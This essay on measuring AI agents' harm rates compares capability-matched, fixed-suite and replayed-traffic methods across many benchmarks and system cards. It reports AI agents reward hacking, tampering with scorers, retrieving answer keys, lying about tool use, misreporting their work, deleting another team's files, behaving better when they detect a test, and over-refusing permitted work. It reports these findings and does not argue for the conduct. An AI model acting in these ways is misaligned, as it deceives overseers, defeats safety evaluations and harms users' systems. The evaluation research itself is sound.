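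Because the ability check is a separate run without the hazard, a cautious agent isn't penalized for declining later. But every task lies within the agent's ability, so the result provides little evidence about how it behaves at its difficulty limit.

Conditioning on relevant action has the same limit. It corrects for agents too weak to do harm, but not for agents strong enough to succeed without cheating. If models A and B took a relevant action in every run on their invented suite, their conditional harm rates would still be 7.0% and 2.9%, and B would still look safer despite its higher propensity. Also excluding honest successes would recover their propensities of 10% and 20%, but it would not work for an agent like C, whose unsafe share of the remaining runs changes with difficulty.

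### A model of propensity with an ideal band

Statistical models of ability usually assume that more ability is better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that propensities are different, because an AI model can have too much of one as well as too little. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance pays most on average, but a reckless model picks the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10.

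Their bilogistic model gives the probability of a correct choice as the product of two S-shaped curves:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's propensity, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper edges of the question's ideal band, the range of propensities that lead to the right choice. The steepness is a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is a base steepness and r is half the band's width. The factor A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the probability stays close to one half at the edges.

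For the choice of bets, the ideal band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, a model with a risk aversion of −1 always chooses correctly. The probability of a correct choice is about 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2, where the model is too cautious.

To test the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. A language model assigned the bands. The researchers then used system prompts to push twelve models towards seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to +3, and found the value of θ that best fitted each set of answers. For most models and propensities, the correlation between the prompted and measured levels was at least 0.9. Exceptions included GPT-4o on introversion, at 0.60.

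The formula has no separate term for capability. The questions are meant to be easy enough that ability doesn't affect the answers. Capability enters later, in a program that predicts whether a model will answer a given question correctly. The researchers trained one version on the abilities each question demands and another on those plus its propensity bands. They compared the two by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. On benchmarks left out of training, the second version's AUROC was higher by 0.019 on average, and it did better for 10 of 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks used in training, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily be chance. Propensity seems to add some information beyond ability, but the test used questions with right answers, not opportunities for an agent to do harm.

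An ideal band suits caution because too little leads to unsafe actions and too much makes an agent refuse permitted work. It suits cheating less well, because a weaker inclination to cheat is never a fault. The band for cheating therefore needs no lower edge, and without one the formula reduces to a single S-shaped curve.

One propensity term would probably not be enough to describe safety as a whole. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks for chat models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

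### The October 2026 battery

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, with 8,376 questions. Most of the propensities, such as conscientiousness, altruism and the need for power, come from human psychology. Each question has an option that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for some other reason.

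One language model wrote each question with an intended band, and another judged the band without seeing the intended one. Both edges of the judged band matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%. This comparison tests whether the questions are consistent with their own scoring guides. Romero and colleagues do not estimate any AI system's propensity and leave agents to future research.

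The battery cannot yet replace a matched harm rate. None of its 28 scales measures reward hacking, and its questions describe situations instead of putting an agent in them. A model's written answers can differ greatly from its behavior. GPT-5.6 endorsed a shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas, then cheated in most of its impossible coding tasks.

### Replacing or checking a matched rate

A model fitted to agents' runs would be more useful. The formulas for A and B are a simple example, where c_m is capability and a_m is propensity. Fitting the same kind of model to agent C's 200 original runs would give an estimated a_m of 34%, because C cheated in 34 of the 100 runs that were not honest successes. The predicted harm rate at 50% honest success would be 17%, close to the 15% the tester measured on fresh tasks.

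Using only the two shortest task lengths would give an estimate of 25% (4 of 16 runs). The model would then predict a 20% harm rate at 20% honest success, but C's counts on longer tasks suggest about 29%. The model predicts well between difficulties the tester has tried, but poorly beyond them.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Matched rate | Each agent's chance of honest success | Agents face different tasks |
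| Conditional rate | The agent did something relevant | Caution may be left out, and the remaining cases differ |
| Ability check before the risk | The agent can do the task without the hazard | Tasks may be far below the frontier |
| Fitted model | Difficulty and ability, through a formula | The formula may be wrong |

Only the fitted model could replace a matched rate, and only if the suite includes tasks on both sides of each agent's frontier. A tester could check the model's prediction against the harm rate on a small set of new frontier tasks. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the new runs are better evidence because they don't depend on the shape of a fitted curve.

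The conditional rate works better as a check on the matched runs. Two agents can both succeed honestly in half their runs and cheat in 10%, while in the remaining 40% one declines and the other makes no progress. If those two outcomes were recorded separately, a buyer could tell which agent's harm rate is likely to rise when its developer makes it more capable.

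## What fixed task sets and replayed traffic measure

Giving every model the same tasks produces a harm rate that mixes ability with propensity. In other respects, this rate is easier to trust than a capability-matched one, because all agents face the same rules and shortcuts. In a matched test, the tasks can differ between agents, so the tester has to show that one agent's rules were not also vaguer or its shortcuts more tempting.

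A developer can also rerun a shared set on every new version of a model. If the scaffold and instructions stay the same, a jump in the harm rate likely comes from the change in model. Reruns take little work because the tester builds the tasks only once. Measuring Agent C's matched rate took 200 runs to find its frontier and 200 more on fresh tasks at that difficulty, and a stronger successor would need new tasks.

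A shared set can also be closer to ordinary work. A company that uses an agent to sort invoices and fix small bugs needs to know how often the agent does harm on those tasks. Model B from the invented example had a harm rate of 10% at its own frontier, but users who gave it only the suite's easier tasks would see a rate of 2.9%.

### Gray Swan's reward-hacking test

Gray Swan says its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, and by early December 2026 it had results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each model attempting every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect.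 In one example, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9%.

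Each score is the average of 25 scenario rates, so one scenario can add at most four percentage points. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first model would be a poor choice for a buyer whose work resembles that scenario, but a very good choice for everyone else. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, according to Faisal, so buyers can see part of this pattern and reweight the results to fit their own work.

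The scores are also imprecise. The 95% range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Five attempts at each of 25 scenarios is 125 runs, or more if some scenarios have several variants, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may come from one cheating run or a few.

Chance cannot explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, but differences in ability could explain part of it. The front page of Gray Swan's tracker gives cheating rates but not honest success rates. In the invented example, a_m was the share of unsafe runs among those that did not end in honest success. For Flash, that share must be at least 62.8%. Astra's share could be that high only if it honestly completed at least 98.7% of its runs. If it completed 90%, the share would be 8%. Unless the tasks were almost trivial for Astra, it was less inclined to cheat on them than Flash was.

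Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. If Fable honestly completed 90% of its runs and Neon 80%, both cheated in about 40% of their remaining runs, and the difference in their overall cheating rates would come entirely from ability. Publishing honest success rates beside the cheating rates would show whether this is the case, and would require no new runs.

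### Agent tests in system cards

Developers often use their own tests to compare a new model with its predecessor. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model went beyond the user's intent more than GPT-5.5 did in agentic coding tasks. Two months later, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

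On a fixed set of tasks, a rise in the harm rate is probably better evidence about propensity than a fall. A stronger model that oversteps more often on the same tasks has probably become more inclined to do so, while one that oversteps less often may only have had less need to. This reasoning assumes that the unsafe action takes little skill, but some ways of exceeding a user's intent may take a lot.

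Which of two models has the higher harm rate can also depend on the setting. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Consistent with this result, OpenAI updated the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a week after publication to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

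Some cards include impossible tasks, on which every model has the same honest success rate, zero. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding tasks, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The corresponding rates on impossible computer-use tasks were 13.3% and 3.8%. Anthropic excluded runs with problems such as tool failures, refusals and cheating from its capability scores. Excluding cheating runs can make a model look more able than it is, as it did for agent C.

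Anthropic's card also includes two tests of destructive or reckless actions. In one, the agent acts on made-up systems (a synthetic backend). The other replays transcripts from Claude Code. A card can therefore contain a limited kind of matched rate, a rate on constructed tasks and a rate on replayed work, each estimating a different quantity.

The main safety claims in Anthropic's system cards are broader than any of these rates. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues partly from capability. It says that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Five weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 rated alignment risk as low rather than very low. Such a rating can worsen because a model has become more capable, even if its harm rate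 on a fixed set of tasks has not changed.

### The test's authors choose the mix

Whoever builds a fixed suite chooses its mix of difficulties, the kinds of temptation, the rules and how closely the tasks resemble real work. Two models can therefore have similar harm rates on one suite and very different ones on another.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test. But peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30% on an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks built to tempt an agent into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated mostly in two environments and almost never in the others.

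Fable 5.2's cheating rate may be low partly because it detected that it was being tested. In one honeypot, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a honeypot. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it suggests that obvious honeypots could make the newer model look much safer than the older one because it is better at detecting them.

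Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives readers almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior, so they cannot correct a harm rate for it.

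The people who build a task suite also decide how much temptation to cheat it includes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects results for Claude Opus 4.6 from very different tests. METR found that the model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. On BrowseComp, a set of web research questions, Anthropic documented 18 runs in which the model tried to recover the answer key, and it succeeded in two. A buyer who asked how often Opus 4.6 cheats could be given either result, though neither test used tasks from the buyer's own work.

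### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer can avoid inventing a task mix by taking tasks from its users. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model, and cut each conversation off right after the sampled message.
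2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and calculate its rate in the new responses. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

In the notation of the invented example, the forecast is

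R_new = Σ q_old(d) × h_new(d)

A replayed rate weights the new model's harm curve by q_old(d), which comes from what people asked the old model. It is therefore a fixed-suite rate in which users, rather than test designers, chose the tasks.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The main results therefore describe a chatbot that sometimes uses tools, not an agent working through a long task.

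Replayed conversations look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each conventional test as evaluations, often because of obvious cues like exam-style questions. Impossible coding tasks were also very easy to recognize as tests. In the reward-hacking tests that included them, the model reasoned about how its overseers would judge it in 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

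### How accurate the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Some were forbidden content, such as sexual material, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about using a tool. The team fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used a method that was changed after GPT-5.4's release.

They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last. The other, which covers only forbidden content, uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The table shows the number of categories in which replay came closer to GPT-5.4's real rate.

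| Replay compared with | All categories | Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Replay was most useful in categories where behavior changed a lot. Where behavior hardly changed, the previous model's rate was usually the better prediction, and over all 20 categories the team found no evidence that replay was more accurate. A developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, so it can't choose the better method for each one.

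In the best-known result, replay correctly predicted whether forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where its rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of the 13 (54%), which is about chance. With only 13 cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100% for replay and from 25% to 81% for the Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories, including misaligned actions, replay predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

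OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000 messages, such a forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

Replay's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between their test setup and the live product. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live product would have cut the largest error in any category to about 2.5-fold. Tool use is central to agents, so this error is a reason for caution in applying replay to them. Replay was useful for detecting the same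 behavior, though. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automatic search of replayed conversations would have caught it before that model's release.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, which excludes rare harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A forecast that misses such failures may be good enough for a harmless-looking shortcut, but not for an agent that can delete a company's records.

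### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's next response may involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, services and accounts. The developer usually cannot rebuild all of these systems as they were. If an unreleased model worked on the live systems instead, it could do the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. The simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code.

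To check the realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same run and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, almost the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, so the judge may have missed the same flaws as the simulator. The team had improved the instructions for both roles over eight rounds.

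The team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, and it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real runs. This is good evidence that the simulated tools did not distort its behavior much, but it does not test a forecast for a different model. The replay predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and checking that requires GPT-5.5's real rates.

Simulated replays may be least realistic where a new model is strongest. The original run helps the simulator when the new agent makes the same tool calls, but Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the agent takes a very different path. Suppose the old agent gave up on a software migration after 40 steps and the new one continues for 200. The simulator has no record of that job to follow for the last 160 steps. Honest work is also likely to be hardest in those steps, so simulation errors could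 distort the part of the harm curve that a matched rate measures.

### A version that outsiders can run

Outside testers cannot see private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts.

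The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. In the main paper, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly identified which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

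Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories that seemed closest to agentic use, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors in those categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so a model had few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

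Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging the responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. One explanation is that everyday conversations reveal a general tendency to behave safely. Sheahan and Carroll give a more cautious explanation, that both methods may mostly be detecting ordinary failures, such as made-up facts and poorly followed instructions, many of which are failures of ability. Two tests can rank models alike because both mix ability with propensity, so the similar rankings do not show that either test separates them.

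### When people bring harder work

A replayed rate weights tasks by past traffic, which OpenAI acknowledges may not match how people use a more capable model. The mismatch could matter a lot for an agent whose harm rate rises with difficulty.

Suppose a developer replaces model A with model B and replays A's traffic, which matches the invented suite. The developer would forecast that the harm rate will fall from 7.0% to 2.9%. If a third of B's work then moves to the harder tasks of the earlier example, the real rate is 6.6%, and if all of it does, the rate doubles to 14.1%. The developer could not detect the error from the replay, because it accurately measured B's behavior on the old tasks.

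Past conversations also end where the old agent stopped being useful, so replaying them leaves out the harder requests that better answers would have prompted. If the agent could do only the first part of a job, its user probably never asked for the second.

So far, this kind of shift has caused OpenAI little trouble. Williams and colleagues compared how GPT-5.4 behaved on conversations from GPT-5.2's time and on conversations from its own. The difference was small compared with the errors from the test setup, at least among the worst forecasts. But both models were chatbots released within months of each other, and the researchers warn that the result isn't evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what a model can do. A sudden jump from agents that can finish an hour's work to agents that can finish a day's would be such a change.

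The WildChat results give a rough idea of how much a bigger shift can worsen forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts were worst where current use had moved furthest from the old conversations, especially for technical and agentic failures. People's requests had changed over two or three years for many reasons, so this does not establish that stronger models attract harder tasks. A developer could check whether they do for its own product by comparing the difficulty of users' tasks before and after each release.

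Replaying the most recent conversations should help. In the OpenAI data, a typical misbehavior rate varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models, although updates to the product's instructions may explain some of that variation. A developer could also sort the replayed tasks by difficulty and report a harm rate for each level. Once the new model was in use, anyone who knew the new mix of tasks could recalculate the overall rate without more runs.

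This works only if the old traffic contains enough hard tasks. To find rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the overall rate for the oversampling. The same technique would provide more runs on hard tasks. But if nobody gave the old agent tasks at the new agent's difficulty limit, the tester has to build them.

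### Unsafe actions per what?

Even with the right tasks, a harm rate depends on what the tester divides by. The same runs of A and B on the invented suite give three different comparisons:

| Unsafe runs per 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Honest successes | 23.8 | 3.4 |
| Runs without honest success | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The first row repeats the fixed-suite rates, and the third gives the two models' propensities. The second row suits a manager who will rerun the agent until a set amount of work is done. B's advantage grows from about twofold to sevenfold because A needs many more runs to complete the same work.

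Published rates use different denominators, and the difference is not always obvious. MIRI cites a review by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. A language model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If the agent had passed 60% of its runs, those cases would make up about 38% of all runs, before counting any failed attempts to find a solution. Comparing the 63% directly with Gray Swan's rates, which are shares of all runs, would therefore exaggerate the difference.

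OpenAI's forecasts are rates per message. The calculator-hacking rate of 35.2 per 100,000 messages would mean about one affected conversation in 285 if each conversation had ten replies and every reply carried the same risk. One message to an agent can start hundreds of tool calls, so a rate per message can cover far more activity for a coding agent than for a chatbot.

The denominator can also be the number of opportunities. Epidemiologists often exclude women who have had a hysterectomy from the denominator for uterine cancer, since they can no longer develop the disease. This raises the rate even though the number of cases stays the same. Similarly, an agent can take a shortcut only in tasks that contain one. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of tasks that contain a shortcut, and 22% of its tasks contain one, as in the terminal tasks that frontier models searched for shortcuts. It would then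 cheat in 2.2% of all its tasks, while a test with a shortcut in every task would give a rate of 10%. The 10% rate is better for comparing how readily two agents cheat, and the 2.2% rate is better for predicting how often users will encounter cheating.

Counts of real incidents often have no denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, without verifying them. To turn this total into a deployment harm rate, we would need to know how many times people used the agents and what share of incidents they reported. The total would grow if agents became less safe, but also if more people used them or more users reported incidents.

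The reports are more useful for deciding what a test should include. A language model classified 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and only 6% as reward hacking, with some reports in more than one category. The share for reward hacking may be low because users notice deleted files more easily than cheating. Even so, a suite that measures only reward hacking would leave out most of what these users complained about. It would also count every incident equally, although the same model rated 41% of the reports as causing no real damage and 3% as severe.

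## How the choice of rate changes conclusions about capability and safety

The claim that more capable agents are safer can mean that a stronger agent does less harm on the same work, or that it is less inclined to do harm when honest work is equally hard for it. The rate on a fixed set of tasks tests the first meaning, and the rate at each model's own difficulty limit tests the second. None of the main published comparisons of capability and safety measures harm at that limit, though a few happen to come close.

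### Cheating on problems that models can mostly solve

For the May 2026 version of *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues ran ten models in the same scaffold on 154 hard programming problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, those that solved more problems reward hacked less often. Across all ten models, the rate of reward hacking showed no significant trend over time.

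Gabor and colleagues caution that the cheating may only have moved to harder tasks, and one comparison fits this. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 0.7% of their runs on the 145 well-posed problems, but in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on METR's more complex tasks. The 0.7% is a single case of cheating, so chance could explain the difference.

The results for commercial coding agents show how much ability can affect a comparison of cheating rates. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, cheated on three of the well-posed problems, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, cheated on one. But Claude Code failed to solve 84 of the problems honestly, compared with 33 for Codex. As a share of the problems each agent failed to solve honestly, the cheating rates were 3.6% for Claude Code and 3.0% for Codex, so nearly all of the threefold difference disappears.

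The nine ambiguous problems come closer to a matched test, because honest solutions rarely pass them. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each solved two honestly, and Claude Code solved one. Codex, which had the best honest record on the well-posed problems, hardcoded answers on four of the ambiguous ones, compared with three for Claude Code and two for Gemini CLI. Nine problems are too few for this ranking to mean much.

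Hacking by Anthropic's reasoning models also declined on the ambiguous problems, which is some evidence that the models had become less inclined to cheat. Later results complicate the trend, because Claude Opus 5 almost never cheated in *EvilGenie* but cheated on most tasks in *ImpossibleBench*.

### A hacking gap that mostly measures failure

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger programming jobs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

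The study tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and six other models, using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a rough measure of capability. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps.

This result is weaker evidence about propensity than it seems. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap is close to the share of hidden tests that a model failed. If two agents each pass 98% of the visible tests, and one passes 60% of the hidden tests and the other 80%, their gaps are 38 and 18 points. The agent that wrote better software has the smaller gap, whether or not either agent tried to cheat.

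Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. In one, an agent asked to build a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More often, agents built features that worked alone but not together. One database program, which Zhao and colleagues say was not a deliberate hack, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because it handled each type of query separately.

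Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap on the compiler task by 25 points. The paper concludes that better tests help when an agent has the ability and lacks only the feedback, but can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

Matching task difficulty to each model would make the gap between visible and hidden test pass rates useless for ranking models. If testers chose tasks on which each model passed half the hidden tests, and every model still passed nearly all the visible ones, every gap would be close to 50 points. The testers would have to count deliberate exploits instead.

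The gap that only one run in ten exceeded also grew with the size of the job, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. A company that switched to a stronger model and gave it much larger jobs could therefore see worse results than before, even though the stronger model did better on the old jobs.

### Office agents with similar success rates

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as office assistants in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. It measured success on 20 ordinary tasks. Another 24 tasks contained a risk, such as a confidential file that the agent might share or an instruction planted in a document. The table gives the results when all six models used the same scaffold, with guides to the services and a list of ten rules, half of them about safety.

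| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe runs on risky tasks | Safe completions of risky tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate and tied for the highest unsafe rate. Li and colleagues conclude that capability and safety do not track together in their sample. The correlation between the first two columns is about −0.08. Without Flash-Lite it rises to 0.88, which would suggest that stronger models are much less safe, but a trend that depends on one model is weak evidence. No difference between any two models remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The 95% range for Opus's unsafe rate runs from 8%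 to 40%.

The last column is more useful than the correlation, because a safe completion is an honest success on a risky task. Four of the models completed between 48% and 50% of the risky tasks safely, so this suite is near the 50% frontier for all four. Their unsafe rates, which range from 10% to 23%, are therefore close to capability-matched rates. If the differences between these rates are real, they reflect propensity more than ability. They cannot show whether greater ability makes agents safer, because the four models were about equally able on these tasks.

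Opus and Flash-Lite are harder to compare. Both acted unsafely in 23% of runs, but Flash-Lite completed far fewer tasks safely. Among runs that were either unsafe or completed safely, 47% were unsafe for Flash-Lite and 32% for Opus. If the formula for models A and B held for both, their harm rates at 50% honest success would be about 16% for Flash-Lite and 23% for Opus. Opus looks safer in the first calculation, which treats Flash-Lite's unproductive runs as lost chances to do harm, and less safe in the second, which assumes that Flash-Lite would do less harm on easier tasks. Running Flash-Lite on easier tasks would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

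Li and colleagues also ran the models without the guides and rules. Success fell to between 0% and 8%, and unsafe rates to between 0% and 4%, mostly because the agents could hardly do anything. The models had not changed, so this is strong evidence that making an agent more capable can make it do more harm. The guides alone raised the unsafe rate, and the rules partly offset the increase. In Gemini CLI, for example, Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 48% of risky runs with only the guides and 33% with both.

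Accounting for how often each model is able to act can reverse a published safety ranking. *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents in simulated project folders, reports harm in 79.6% of runs for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 72.4% for the older DeepSeek-V3. But V3 failed to find any workable approach in 26.1% of runs, compared with 13.8% for V3.2. If those failures never overlapped with harm, the harm rates among the remaining runs were 92.3% for V3.2 and 98.0% for V3, which makes V3.2 look slightly safer.

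*LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents on long tasks, excludes failed runs and finds that stronger models are generally safer. But Tang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between phone agents' general ability and their safe choices in cases where the agents took a relevant action.

### Tasks with no honest way to succeed

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models a choice between two tools that were supposed to achieve the same result. One was safe, and the instructions prohibited the other and described the damage it would do. The 979 scenarios covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and attempts by an AI system to copy or spread itself. The safe tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 messages that increased the pressure on it, for example by mentioning an approaching deadline or threatening to replace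 it.

The main score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool at least once. It ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and averaged 46.9%. Misunderstanding the rules cannot explain much of this tool use, because the models' answers identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99% of cases.

No model could succeed honestly in *PropensityBench*, so its scores compare models at the same honest success rate, zero. The scores also depend less on skill than those in *ImpossibleBench*, because the forbidden tool needed no inputs and always worked. This makes *PropensityBench* one of the cleanest published tests of whether more capable models are less inclined to do harm.

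Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between the scores and ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Their text describes this as a slight link between capability and safety, but their chart caption describes it as a slight link between capability and harm. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.50 to 0.64. LMArena also measures how much people like a model's answers, which may be a poor measure of its ability as an agent.

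*AURA-Eval* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of strong models. All 20 models it tested acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to do what the user asked than when there was. For leading proprietary models, the rate of unsafe action rose from 5.4–7.4% with a safe option to 26.8–40.0% without one. Open-weight models acted unsafely in 12.0–21.5% of cases with a safe option and 36.5–52.0% of all cases, so their rates without a safe option must have been higher than the overall figures. The leading models therefore kept most of their advantage when there was no safe option, but that advantage may come from more safety training rather than greater ability.

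Stronger models generally cheated more on the impossible coding tasks of Zhong and colleagues. The three tests with zero honest success thus show three different trends as capability increases, which is hard to reconcile with capability having any single effect on propensity.

### Random errors and consistent ones

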